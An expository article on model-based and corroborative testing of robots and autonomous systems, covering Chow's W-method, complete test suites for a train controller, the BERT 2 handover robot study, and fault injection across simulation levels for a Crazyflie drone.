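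Without a rule for silence, a controller that never replied would conform to every model, because it would give no forbidden output. The definition therefore counts silence, known as quiescence, as an output, and the silent controller fails unless the model allows silence at that point. A tester can observe silence only by waiting, and has to decide for how long. *Time for Quiescence* (Brandán Briones et al., 2025) builds the waiting time into the model as a time-out, and *Quiescence in Concert* (2026) extends the theory to systems with several channels.

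If the model specifies a reaction to every input in every state, a system conforms to it exactly when every run of the system, including its silences, is also a run of the model (*Talking quiescence*, 2012). This is the same condition, R ⊆ M, that defines an over-approximation, so the looser the reference model, the more systems conform to it.

Physical systems also need tolerances. *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (Peleska, 2013) describes RT-Tester, a test tool that lets the engineer specify how far each output's value may deviate and how early or late it may change. Engineers have used the tool on the turn indicators of Mercedes cars. In a simplified version of that system, the lights must stay on for 340 milliseconds. A light that stays on for 346 milliseconds passes if the tolerance is 10 milliseconds but fails if it is 5. The continuous motion of a robot requires a different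 kind of conformance check, which compares measured paths with those that a model permits.

### Chow's W-method

A model with a loop has infinitely many runs, so no finite set of tests can prove conformance unless the tester assumes something about the system. In the 1970s, Chow and Vasilevskii independently found that it is enough to assume a limit on the number of the system's states. Their W-method applies to deterministic state machines that the tester can reset to the initial state before each test. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) gives a modern account of the method.

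Consider a small robot with two buttons, F for "faster" and S for "stop". The reference model has three states.

| State | F | S |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | low gear, go to Slow | brake, stay in Stopped |
| Slow | high gear, go to Fast | brake, go to Stopped |
| Fast | beep, stay in Fast | brake, go to Stopped |

The tester builds the suite in three steps.

1. Find a sequence of inputs that leads to each state. Stopped needs none, Slow needs F, and Fast needs FF.
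2. Find inputs that tell the states apart. Here a single F is enough, since it produces low gear, high gear or a beep depending on the state. Other machines may need several sequences.
3. Combine them. Take each sequence from the first step, add either nothing or one more button, and finish with F.

This gives nine sequences. Some are duplicates, and others are merely the beginnings of longer ones. Four tests remain.

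| Test | Expected outputs |
|---|---|
| SF | brake, low gear |
| FSF | low gear, brake, low gear |
| FFSF | low gear, high gear, brake, low gear |
| FFFF | low gear, high gear, beep, beep |

If the robot's program has at most three states and passes all four tests, it gives the right output for every sequence of button presses, however long.

The final F in each test is essential. Suppose that pressing S in Fast makes the program brake correctly but leaves it in Slow instead of Stopped. The sequence SFSFFFS uses all six transitions of the model, but the faulty program gives the right output at every step because the sequence ends before the wrong state affects the output. In the test FFSF, the last F produces high gear instead of low gear and reveals the fault.

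Suppose the program has a fourth state that the model lacks, which it enters after one beep. In this state, F still makes the robot beep, but S no longer applies the brakes. The robot passes all four tests because none of them contains a beep followed by S. To catch such faults, the tester allows for one extra state and inserts up to two arbitrary buttons in the third step instead of one. The new suite has eight tests, including FFFSF, which fails when the robot doesn't brake.

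In general, the suite for a program with up to k extra states is

T = P · I^(≤k+1) · W.

P contains the sequences that reach the states, I^(≤k+1) contains every sequence of at most k + 1 inputs, and W contains the sequences that tell the states apart. The dots mean that the tester joins one sequence from each set, in that order. For the two-button robot, each extra state doubles the number of tests.

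| Extra states allowed | Tests | Button presses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 13 |
| 1 | 8 | 34 |
| 2 | 16 | 84 |
| 3 | 32 | 200 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 54,272 |

A counter can easily add more than ten states. If a counter overflow made the brakes fail only after the 256th beep, the program would have 256 extra states, and the test suite guaranteed to find the fault would contain about 5 × 10⁷⁷ tests. A tester who suspected the counter could find the fault with a single test.

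More inputs make the growth steeper. According to *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016), the worst-case length of a suite is proportional to the cube of the number of states in the model, multiplied by the number of inputs raised to the power k + 1. Testing therefore remains practical with a larger model, but becomes impractical as uncertainty about the program increases k.

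### Complete tests for a train controller

A test suite is complete if, under stated assumptions, every correct program passes it and every faulty program fails at least one test. In 2013, Peleska wrote that running such suites was generally infeasible in practice. In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) argued that such suites had become practical for individual software modules, but not for whole vehicles. They proposed complete suites for the modules and a different kind of test for the assembled system.

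The example is an autonomous freight train. Ten times a second, its controller decides whether to accelerate, coast or brake. The decision depends on the train's position and speed, the controller's confidence in that position, the speed limit, how far the train is permitted to travel, and whether a sensor has detected an obstacle. Position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a tester cannot try every one.

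The solution is to group the inputs into equivalence classes, within which the model treats all values alike. The controller's model contains conditions such as "the confidence is at least 0.9" and "the speed is above the limit". Each combination of true and false conditions forms one class. When the power is off, the other inputs do not matter, so all inputs with the power off belong to a single class. Another class covers a train travelling above the speed limit, far from its destination, with no obstacle ahead and high confidence in its position.

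The tester treats the 28 classes as inputs to a machine with six states. Eder and colleagues applied the H-method, a later refinement of the W-method, and obtained about 600 tests. Each has at most four steps: up to two to reach a state, one to try an input there, and one to identify the resulting state. The tester then replaces each class with one concrete set of values. For example, the first step of one test turns on the power while the train has no permission to move, and the controller should not accelerate. In the second step, the train receives permission to travel 10,000 metres, with a confidence of 0.95, and the controller should accelerate.

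The suite is complete only under two assumptions about the program:

- It has no more than the six control states in the model. By the worst-case formula, allowing for one more would multiply the suite by 28, to about 17,000 tests, and allowing for two would take it to about 470,000.
- It uses the same conditions as the model. Suppose that a programmer typed 0.8 instead of 0.9 as the minimum confidence. A test with 0.95 and another with 0.5 would both give the right output, but at 0.85 the train would run at full speed when it should slow down.

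Testers usually have to take such assumptions on trust. Eder and colleagues propose checking them by static analysis, in which a tool examines the source code without running it. Developers of safety-critical software have to make that code available anyway. A proof of correctness needs both the analysis, which would have to find the wrong 0.8, and the tests, which would find wrong outputs and wrong transitions between states.

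The W-method is guaranteed to find every fault even if a program has more states than the tester allowed for, as long as each state is within k inputs of a state reached by one of the sequences in P. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) proves a general form of this result and gives an example in which the H-method lacks this wider guarantee. Engineers who use the H-method's smaller suite therefore rely more on the bound on the number of states being correct.

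Even a complete test suite covers only the module and the model it was made for. The 600 tests check the controller's decision module and supply speed and position as given values. A separate module calculates those values by averaging four position estimates and working out the speed from the change in the average. With the formulas in the paper, if one of four equally trusted estimates jumps by 1 metre, the average moves by 25 centimetres, and the calculated speed is off by 5 m/s in that cycle. Such an error could make the decision module brake at the wrong moment even if it had passed every test.

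The suite also can't show that the model describes what people want. Aviation standards require engineers to trace each test to a requirement, and agreement with a model does not satisfy that rule. Eder and colleagues therefore suggest testing each module with a second suite derived from the written requirements.

### Test agents for the whole train

Joining the module tests would not produce a useful test of the whole train. In one module test, the train sets off, then suddenly appears to be almost at its destination and has to brake. Next it is stationary and far from the destination again, and the test ends while it is accelerating. A module should handle such inputs because sensors can fail, but this sequence would not occur on a normal journey. The method produces such sequences because it takes the shortest route to every state.

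Eder and colleagues propose testing the complete system over whole journeys. They arrange the possible journeys in a tree, where each branch is a sequence of situations and each situation includes the laws of motion that apply there. A computer can build part of the tree from the module models, but experts still have to decide which transitions belong only to failures and where a sensible journey ends.

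Software agents would then run many journeys at once, most of them in simulation on cloud computers and some on the real train. Some agents simulate the surroundings, while others operate the test equipment on the train to corrupt a sensor reading or make an obstacle appear on the track. A coordinating agent records which transitions the tests have covered and assigns the missing ones. The agents choose each step while the test is running, as in the online tests for rovers. In other tests, similar agents can simulate a robot's human partner.

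Eder and colleagues also suggest how to decide how many tests must run on the real train: the tests should cover every transition of the module models that occurs in normal operation. The module tests have already shown that the program matches the models, so covering a model's transitions also covers the program's. This depends on the two assumptions behind the module tests. If the program has a hidden state, the journeys can cover the whole model without entering that state.

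The paper is a proposal and reports no results from running the tests on a train or its software. Certification is also an obstacle, because aviation rules always require some tests on the real hardware. Eder and colleagues expect that regulators would have to revise the standards before they could accept system tests in the cloud in place of the rest. The proposal also leaves out neural networks, whose behaviour engineers cannot specify in this way, and systems too complex for one comprehensive model. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues later designed a scenario library for rovers that addresses the problem of complex systems.

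## A robot that hands objects to people

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers in Liverpool and Bristol checked a robot called BERT 2, which hands objects to people. They used a formal model, a simulation and tests with volunteers. In their first formal model, the robot succeeded almost 100% of the time, but the volunteers completed only 88 of 100 handovers.

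### One handover and three ways to check it

BERT 2 is a humanoid torso with two arms. The handover is part of a larger job in which the robot and a person assemble a table. The person tells the robot to start. The robot picks up the object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the object and pulls on it gently. The robot then checks three conditions:

- Gaze: the person's head is turned towards the object.
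- Pressure: the person is taking the object's weight.
- Location: the person's hand is on the object.

The robot should let go of the object if all three conditions are met, and otherwise keep its grip. The main requirement was that at least 95% of attempts succeed, which the researchers considered acceptable in a factory. They also set a lower threshold of 60% for a research prototype.

The more realistic methods could cover fewer cases.

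| | Formal model | Simulation | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's software | simplified by hand | real control code | real control code |
| Person | never makes a mistake | a floating head and hand | ten volunteers |
| Physical forces | none | approximated | real |
| Cases covered | every run of a model with 42,960 states | 100 runs, later 500 | 100 handovers |

Webster and colleagues call their approach corroborative verification. Engineers check the same requirement with several methods and compare the results. If the results disagree, the engineers look for a mistake in the models, the tools, or how they expressed the requirement, then correct it and repeat the comparison.

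The formal model consists of nine probabilistic timed automata running in parallel. These are state machines with clocks, in which a step can have several outcomes, each with a stated probability. Four describe the person's decisions, gaze, hand pressure and hand location, four describe the robot's decisions and its three sensors, and one keeps time. The clock advances by 10 seconds when the robot moves its hand, for example, and by a tenth of a second for each sensor reading. The model checker PRISM analyzes every run and calculates the probability that the requirement holds.

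### From almost 100% to 88%

The researchers had no measurements of the sensors at first, so they assumed each reading was correct 95% of the time. PRISM then calculated a success rate of 99.9995%. The rate was so high because the modelled robot could keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds. All three sensors are right at once in 0.95³, or about 86%, of attempts, so six independent attempts would all fail about 8 times in a million.

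The researchers then simulated the handover, and in early runs the object slipped from the robot's hand. The formal model had no state in which this could happen, so changing the sensor probabilities would never have revealed the fault. The program that assessed the simulated runs could also have missed it, because it started checking only after the sensors reported that the person was ready. The researchers rewrote the program to start when the robot grasped the object and to keep checking that the object was still in the hand. With this change, 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded.

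The simulator exaggerated how often the object slipped. When the real BERT 2 grasped and carried the object 100 times, its grip failed 3 times, compared with about 20 in the simulation. Some of the simulator's values for the object and the robot's joints were still defaults or placeholders. The success rate was still above 60% with both methods, so the researchers went on to trials with volunteers.

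Each of the ten volunteers practised until they had completed three handovers in a row, then attempted ten more. They succeeded 88 times out of 100, with individual scores from 6 to 10. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 80% to 93%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the robot fell short of the required 95%.

Videos and sensor logs showed the causes of the 12 failures. In seven, the person's pull was too gentle for the robot to detect. In three, the motion-tracking system briefly lost the object and reported it in the wrong place. The object slipped in the other two.

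The researchers then tuned the simulator to reproduce these faults. They replaced the placeholder values with better estimates and made the simulated tracking system misplace the object in 3.1% of readings. They also reduced the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1, by trial and error, until the pressure sensor failed about as often as it had with the volunteers. In 500 new runs, 87.8% of handovers succeeded.

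| | Volunteers | Tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Successful handovers | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Object slipped | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Pull not detected | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| Hand location wrong | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Control program crashed | 0% | 0.2% |

The overall rates match more closely than the individual ones because some of the differences cancel out, and Webster and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the simulator look more accurate than it is.

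The crash occurred in a single run, and nobody had anticipated it. The robot's motion planner did not respond within two seconds, and the control program had no instructions for handling that. The load on the computer running the simulation may have caused the delay, but the researchers could not rule out the same crash on the real robot, so they included it in the formal model.

### Four changes to the formal model

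The revised formal model gave a success rate of 88.0%. The researchers reached this figure in four steps.

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Use the sensor error rates from the trials | 99.9995% |
| Let each sensor give only one result per handover | 90.0% |
| Add a 2% chance that the grip fails | 88.2% |
| Add a 0.2% chance that the control program crashes | 88.0% |

More accurate sensor figures made almost no difference, because the model misapplied them. The 7.1% error rate for pressure meant that the sensor had failed in 7 of the 98 handovers in which the object did not slip. The model applied this rate to each reading, then let the robot try again. This treated the readings as independent, so the failures almost disappeared in the model. But if someone is pulling too gently, the next reading will probably fail for the same reason.

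Engineers can make the same mistake whenever they reduce a sensor, or a neural network that interprets images, to an error rate. They need to know whether the rate applies to each reading or to a whole task, and whether errors tend to occur together.

The correction also made the model smaller. Entering the error rates from the trials had already cut it from 42,960 states to 31,120, and limiting each sensor to one result halved that to about 15,600. PRISM took about 40 seconds to build the final version and less than a tenth of a second to calculate the success rate. Each simulated handover took 69 seconds, so running 500 in sequence would take almost ten hours.

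### Generating the person's actions

In all 500 simulated runs, the person performed the same sequence of high-level actions, and only the details varied. The researchers obtained such sequences from a separate model in UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, using a two-stage method of model-based testing that Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues had developed for the same robot in *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015).

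The first stage produces the sequence of actions. The engineer uses UPPAAL to check whether the robot can release the object, and UPPAAL returns a run in which the robot does so. Deleting the robot's steps from this run leaves a script for the person: give the start command, wait for the robot's announcement, reply, then look at the object and take hold of it.

The second stage fills in the numbers, so a pause of 40 units becomes two seconds, and "gaze correct" becomes a head position and angle chosen at random from ranges that count as looking at the object. The simulated person then carries out the script, and the robot's real control code responds. Engineers could instead feed sensor readings and messages directly to the code, but they would find it hard to invent a realistic combination with the right timing.

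Araiza-Illan and colleagues compared four tests from the UPPAAL model with 100 random sequences of actions and 100 partly random sequences that always began by activating the robot correctly. The four model-based tests exercised all five requirements. None of the other 200 got the robot to release the object, so they never ran that part of its code.

However, the random sequences were a weak baseline. The person only has to perform a normal handover correctly for the robot to release the object, and an engineer writing tests by hand would probably try that first. The model-based tests were also designed to reach the situations that the coverage measure counted.

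*Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger comparison using 11 automatic checks. Four model-based tests again triggered all the checks. In one of these tests, the robot hit the person while moving faster than the safety limit. None of the 100 random and 100 partly random tests triggered the check for such a collision. But two of the fully random tests revealed a fault that the model-based tests did not find: the robot could close its hand when the person was too close.

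The researchers also counted combinations of what the person does and how the robot responds. Of the 20 combinations that correct code could produce, the random tests reached 7. The model-based tests, which the researchers aimed at the missing combinations, reached 18. The other two, in which the person never starts the robot or never gives the second command, occurred only in random tests.

*Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) extended the task to handing over up to four table legs. It added a third method, in which the model consists of belief-desire-intention agents, small programs that store beliefs and goals and choose plans to suit them. To generate a test, the engineer gives the agents a set of beliefs, such as that the person is bored, and records what the agents do. The table shows in how many of each method's 160 tests the robot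 broke each rule.

| Rule | Random | Timed automata | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide within the time limit | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release the leg if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Keep hold of the leg if the person is not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 31 | 2 | 4 |

These are counts of failed tests, not separate faults, so a single fault could account for all 50 failures in the first row. Model-based tests were better at finding faults in the late stages of the handover, which a person reaches only by cooperating. Random tests were much better at finding the danger from the robot's closing hand, perhaps because a simulated person who ignores the procedure is more likely to have a hand in the wrong place.

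The agent model took about 6 hours to write and the timed automata about 10.5 hours. For a second robot, which fetched food and did chores in a flat with a small dog, the models offered little advantage. All three methods found violations of the same four requirements. The robot often collided with the dog and fell over, which ended the test before any complicated sequence of requests could affect the result.

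### Whether agreement raises confidence

Webster and colleagues obtained final figures of 88.0% from the formal model, 87.8% from simulation and 88.0% from the trials. They argue that this agreement justifies more confidence than any one method could. However, they had used the trial results to adjust both the formal model and the simulation.

For the formal model, the agreement was almost inevitable. Once each sensor gives only one result, the success rate is simply the product of four numbers that the researchers entered:

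(91/98) × (95/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880.

The first three are the rates at which the pressure sensor, the location sensor and the grip worked in the trials. Multiplying them takes only a calculator and had to give roughly the trials' own success rate. If the researchers had used the 3% grip failure rate from their earlier hardware trials instead of 2%, the result would have been 87.1%.

The simulator's close match also doesn't show that it is accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. Samples of 500 and 100 handovers would typically differ by two or three points even if the simulator and the robot had the same true success rate. A stronger test would be to change the task, for instance by using a heavier object, and use both models, unchanged, to predict the success rate before measuring it.

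Eight of the ten volunteers in the trials worked in robotics or were studying it, and all ten had practised and were trying to succeed. Statistical tests showed no effect of experience, but with only two newcomers, the tests could have detected only a large effect. The newcomers completed 16 of 20 handovers and the others 72 of 80, but two of the newcomers' four failures were slips, which the researchers classed as faults of the robot's grip. Webster and colleagues considered the group large enough to demonstrate their method, and they claim the 88% completion rate only for people who know the robot and cooperate with it.

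Webster and colleagues also accept that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate. They argue for using all three methods partly because of what the disagreements revealed. Simulation exposed the slipping before any volunteer took part, and 500 runs revealed a crash that had not appeared in 100 real handovers. These discoveries support their case better than the final agreement does, because they did not depend on tuning. Webster and colleagues add that engineers can now use the corrected models to explore other situations, although failure rates measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

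The comparison is fairer for the robot's other requirements, because the researchers did not adjust the models to make these results agree. The table shows how many of the checks triggered by the tests succeeded.

| Requirement | Formal model | Tuned simulator | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release unless the person is ready | always met | 53 of 53 | never tested |
| Release if the person is ready | met with probability 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
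| Hand does not close when the person is too close | not modelled | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| Robot starts at restricted speed | not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Hand moves slower than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | not modelled | never tested | 90 of 90 |

The starting speed is the best example of independent support. In both the simulation and the trials, the robot sometimes exceeded its speed limit when it reset its position, and the researchers had not tuned the simulator to reproduce this. The support is not fully independent, because both methods used the same control code and the same program to check the speed. The paper's text gives 78 violations in the trials, but its table shows that 78 is the number of passes.

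The first requirement is that the robot never releases the object too early, since doing so could drop it on someone. PRISM found that the model is certain to meet this requirement, but that result is weak evidence about the real robot. All the volunteers were ready in every handover, so the researchers could not measure how often the sensors mistake an unready person for a ready one. They set that error rate to zero in the model. They also assumed that the modelled person always looks, pulls and places their hand correctly.

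The results for the second requirement differ because "ready" had different meanings. In the simulation, the person counted as ready when the sensors reported it, so the check ignored sensor errors. In the trials, the researchers judged readiness from what the person was actually doing. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop that discussed the BERT 2 study, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question how engineers can be sure that different methods are verifying the same property. They also consider it an open question how to combine the results into a single level of confidence.

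### Later uses

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, applied corroborative verification to five robots that move carriers around a cloakroom and had to stay out of an area in front of the fire exit. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with simplified physics, 10 with detailed physics and 5 trials with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. An IEEE conference published the study in 2025.

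Robots entered the forbidden area in both kinds of simulation and in the real trials. This was not very surprising, since they searched at random and had no information about where the exit was. A PRISM model also showed the violation, but the researchers had calculated its probabilities from the simulations, so it added little independent evidence.

The problem appeared more serious in the real trials than in the detailed simulations. On average, a robot was in the forbidden area for 73 seconds of a real trial, compared with 46 seconds of a detailed simulation. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 44 seconds, compared with 11. Abeywickrama and colleagues did not tune the simulator to remove these differences, so their figures give a better idea of its accuracy than the final figures for BERT 2. With only five real trials, though, they could not tell how much of the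 difference was due to chance.

A master's dissertation from the University of Manchester, *Corroborative Verification and Validation of an Autonomous Warehouse Inspection Robot* (2025), combines PRISM with detailed simulation. Farrell and colleagues say the main open problem is extending the approach beyond narrowly defined tasks. Webster and colleagues suggest dividing complex interactions into parts as simple as a handover. Engineers would then have to check how the parts affect one another, because a robot that has just dropped a table leg may start the next handover in different conditions from those in which its success rate was measured.

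## A small drone tested at four levels of abstraction

Webster and colleagues did not know in advance which faults their handover robot had, so they could not count the faults that all three of their methods missed. Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2023), in *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, avoided this problem through fault injection. They deliberately added ten faults, one at a time, to the software of a small drone. Six of them disturbed the real drone's flight. In simulated flights, eight caused trouble when an imitation of the drone's computer ran the software, but only four did when the drone's own computer ran it.

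The drone was a Crazyflie, a small quadcopter whose maker, Bitcraze, publishes its software and hardware designs. In the tests it flew to a fixed list of positions, so it was not acting autonomously, but an autonomous drone needs the same kind of control software to carry out its decisions.

### What each setup replaces with a model

The drone's controller works in a feedback loop. Sensors measure how the drone is moving, the software estimates its position from the measurements and adjusts the motors, and the resulting movement changes the next measurements. Engineers would therefore learn little about how the drone will fly by testing the software on its own. Instead, they replace other parts of the loop with models and name each setup after the real part it adds.

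| Setup | Control software | Computer | Drone and air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | equations | none | simulated |
| Software in the loop | real code | emulated | simulated |
| Hardware in the loop | real code | real | simulated |
| Real physics in the loop | real code | real | real |

An emulator is a program that imitates a computer closely enough to run software compiled for it. Möllerström and Nyberg Carlsson (2021) had developed one for this drone, described in *Emulation of the Crazyflie 2.1 Hardware for Embedded Control System Testing*. In the hardware setup, a cable connects the drone's processor to a second computer, which pauses the processor whenever the software is due to read the motion sensor. The second computer reads the motor commands, simulates the next millisecond of flight, writes the new sensor values into the processor's memory and lets the processor continue.

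Even without added faults, the drone flew slightly differently in each setup. It measures its sideways movement with a downward-facing camera, which cannot detect movements smaller than a pixel. It therefore wobbled around its target in every setup except the model setup, whose equations did not account for pixels. The modelled drone also lost height when it tilted to move sideways, whereas the real code corrected for this. Only the real drone shook during take-off, because the simulated physics left out the turbulence near the ground.

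Engineers often assume that these setups form a hierarchy, in which each one finds all the faults that a more abstract one finds, and more. Mandrioli and colleagues find this assumption, often unstated, in earlier research, which commonly calls the setups "testing levels". The assumption is still common. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes the first three setups as levels of increasing fidelity, and *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) arranges software, hardware and flight tests as successive stages. Starting with simulation makes sense either way, because it protects the drone. But if the hierarchy held, a team with a working hardware setup could stop using its software setup without missing any faults.

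### One flight and ten faults

Every test used the same ten-second flight. The drone rose to 0.5 m. After two seconds it moved 0.2 m along one axis, and after six seconds it moved back and went 0.2 m along the other axis. The researchers kept the movements small because larger ones make the camera and the height sensor less accurate.

They measured performance by the integrated squared error,

E = Σ |p(t) − r(t)|²,

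where p(t) is the drone's position at time t and r(t) is the position it should have. The published figures fit a sum taken every millisecond, with distances in metres. A drone that never leaves the ground is 0.5 m too low for 10,000 milliseconds and 0.2 m off to one side for 8,000 of them. This gives 0.25 × 10,000 + 0.04 × 8,000 = 2,820, and the simulated drones that failed to take off scored 2,813.

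The simulated setups gave the same result every time, so the researchers counted any rise of more than a few units as a failure. They allowed a rise of 20 in real flights because a healthy drone's position varied by up to 10 cm between flights. The unmodified drone crashed immediately in four of its 30 flights, possibly because a moving part in the motion sensor had stuck. A single crash was therefore weak evidence of a software fault. The researchers repeated the flights that ended in an immediate crash, but tested the other faults in only one real flight each.

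They left the model setup out of the comparison because it contains none of the real code and they could reproduce only four of the ten faults with it. The table gives the error for each of the other setups.

| Change to the code | Software | Hardware | Real flight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 135 | 202 | |
| Motor command always rounds down to zero | fails (2,813) | fails (2,813) | fails (2,488) | The faulty code runs in every setup |
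| Starting position is wrong by 1.5 m | fails (1,856) | fails (1,869) | fails (1,400) | The faulty code runs in every setup |
| Speed estimate uses inconsistent rotation data | fails (4,758) | fails (4,130) | fails (3,954) | The faulty code runs in every setup |
| Position estimate overwrites values too early | passes (134) | passes (134) | passes (214) | The controller corrects the effect |
| Bytes in accelerometer readings change places | fails (2,841) | passes (134) | fails (210,345) | The hardware setup skips this code |
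| Two gyroscope axes change places | fails (13,464) | passes (134) | fails (272,562) | The hardware setup skips this code |
| Position estimate starts on a timer, not a sensor signal | fails (172,849) | passes (139) | passes (200) | The emulator distorts time |
| Camera measurements use a different timer | fails (131,575) | passes (136) | passes (202) | The emulator distorts time |
| System clock runs 20% slow | passes (133) | passes (135) | fails (245) | The simulated physics uses the same clock |
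| Two parts of the code define a motor variable differently | fails (157) | fails (192) | passes (218) | Only the simulated setups read the variable |

The first two faults were real bugs, which Bitcraze's engineers suggested because they had struggled to reproduce and identify them. The researchers wrote the other eight to match common types of fault in two surveys of robot developers.

The wrong starting position had reached users. In *initial state*, a thread on Bitcraze's forum, yuhsiang (2021) reported that a drone with the latest software started with a position estimate of 1.5 m instead of zero. A Bitcraze developer replied that someone seemed to have changed the number accidentally. Any of the three setups would have revealed the bug in one short flight, so running a test and checking the position mattered more here than which setup was used.

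The error figures for this bug look too small. The drone flies to a false zero and stays 1.5 m from where it should be, which should add 2,250 to the error every second, yet the software setup recorded 1,856 for the whole flight. The paper says the simulated figures are based on the drone's true position, but 1,856 fits the drone's estimated position better, because the estimated error shrinks as the drone approaches the false zero. In real flight, the researchers had only the estimate. The bug counts as a failure either way, but a measure based on the estimate could miss a fault that slowly makes the estimate drift from the true position.

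### Swapped bytes that the hardware setup could not reveal

The accelerometer fault swaps the most and least significant bytes of each reading. In a two-byte number, this turns 1 into 256. The drone crashed immediately in the software setup and in reality, but flew normally in the hardware setup.

The difference comes from where each setup inserts the simulated readings. The emulator imitates the motion sensor, so the code that reads the sensor runs as it would on the drone. The hardware setup uses the real processor, but the second computer writes finished readings directly into memory, so the faulty code never runs. The fault that swaps two gyroscope axes went undetected for the same reason.

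Custom test hardware could have prevented this by sending simulated signals through the processor's input pins. The researchers used the drone as sold because they could inject the faults consistently without custom hardware.

Some engineers would not call this setup "hardware in the loop". *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) uses "processor in the loop" for a flight processor connected to a simulator, and "hardware in the loop" for tests that add parts such as sensors and actuators. In *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025), a study of small drones, the hardware in the loop is the onboard computer and the ground station. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that a single experiment can mix real and simulated parts. The name of a setup is therefore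 a poor guide to the faults that the setup can reveal, so engineers need a list of the code and components that actually run.

### A slow clock and two timing changes

The drone's operating system normally counts 1,000 ticks per second. One fault reduced this to 800, so each tick took 1.25 milliseconds instead of one. The error rose from 202 to 245 in real flight but did not change in either simulated setup. Both setups simulate one millisecond of physics for each tick, so when the clock slows down, the simulated drone slows down with it.

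The real-flight result comes from one flight, and the researchers based their margin of 20 on how much the position varied between flights, not on how much the error varied. Still, they could see the disturbance in the plotted flight path, and the explanation for the simulated results does not depend on the size of the error.

Keeping the software and the physics in step also helps make simulated tests repeatable. When Valle and colleagues simulated a small rover with software whose timing varied from run to run, identical tests could follow different paths or even give different verdicts. A physics simulation that ran in real time could expose the Crazyflie's slow clock in the hardware setup, but it would be difficult to build and might introduce some of this variation.

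The other two timing changes disturbed the flight only in the software setup. Normally, a signal from the motion sensor starts each new estimate of the drone's position. One change replaced this signal with a fixed pause. The other used a different timer to measure the interval over which the camera records movement. The software needs that interval to calculate speed, so if the timer counted two milliseconds when only one had passed, the calculated speed would be half the true speed.

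On the real processor, the timers agreed closely enough for both changes to be harmless. In the emulator, the operating system's clock sometimes failed to advance. The researchers' program kept the emulator running until the clock caught up. This kept the clock in step with the physics but not with the other timers, so the resulting failures were false alarms. Mandrioli and colleagues consider the fixed pause poor programming because it makes the timing less regular, but accept that the second change is not strictly a fault as long as the timers agree.

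### A motor variable and an error that feedback hides

The motor fault imitates the mismatch of units between two pieces of software that led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. One part of the drone's code stores a motor command as a fraction below 1, while another part expects a whole number on a different scale. The real drone flies normally because its software writes this variable but never reads it. The simulated setups cannot read the commands from the motors, so they use the variable to determine whether the drone is in the air. The wrong value then disturbs the position estimate, because the software corrects that estimate for contact with the ground.

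Mandrioli and colleagues interpret the mismatch as either a false alarm from the simulated setups or a sign of dead code, meaning code that has no effect on the drone. The second interpretation is useful to a programmer because the mismatch could start to matter once someone wrote new code that used the variable.

One fault did not disturb any of the flights. The code that updates the position estimate overwrote some old values before it had finished using them, so it did not perform the specified calculation. The controller continually corrects errors in the drone's movement, including those caused by this fault. The fault might still matter in wind, because the mathematical guarantees of the design no longer apply. To detect it, the researchers would have needed a harder flight or a direct check of the calculation, rather than more realistic hardware.

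### Whether the setups form a hierarchy

Taking real flight as the standard, the software and hardware setups were equally accurate, but they made different mistakes.

| Result | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as real flight | 6 | 6 |
| False alarms | 3 | 1 |
| Missed faults | 1 | 3 |

The swapped bytes on this one drone are enough to disprove the assumption that a less abstract setup always finds more faults.

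The results do not support, for every pair of setups, the stronger claim by Mandrioli and colleagues that the faults found in one setup are neither a subset nor a superset of those found in another. All four faults that disturbed the hardware setup also disturbed the software setup. Simulation found faults that flight tests missed only if the motor variable and the two timing changes count as faults. Of the six faults that affected the real drone, the software setup found five, and the hardware setup found three of those five. If only these six are counted, the setups do form a hierarchy, but the software setup ranks above the hardware setup.

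A better hardware setup could change that ranking. According to the paper's explanations, custom test hardware would have revealed the swapped bytes and axes and avoided the false alarm about the motor variable, and simulating the physics in real time would have revealed the slow clock. With both improvements, the hardware setup should agree with real flight on all ten changes. The study therefore shows that engineers cannot assume the usual order holds, but not that it fails in every well-equipped laboratory.

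### Designing setups to differ

Mandrioli and colleagues recommend making the setups differ as much as possible in what they leave out, instead of making each one as realistic as possible. They expect this to help engineers find more faults and locate them. They illustrate how it helps locate faults with a motor that should turn to a given angle. A mistake in a calculation makes the motor oscillate after each command, and so does running the control program every 0.06 seconds instead of every 0.05. Engineers can tell the two faults apart with a test that includes the software but not the hardware, because only the calculation mistake would still cause oscillation.

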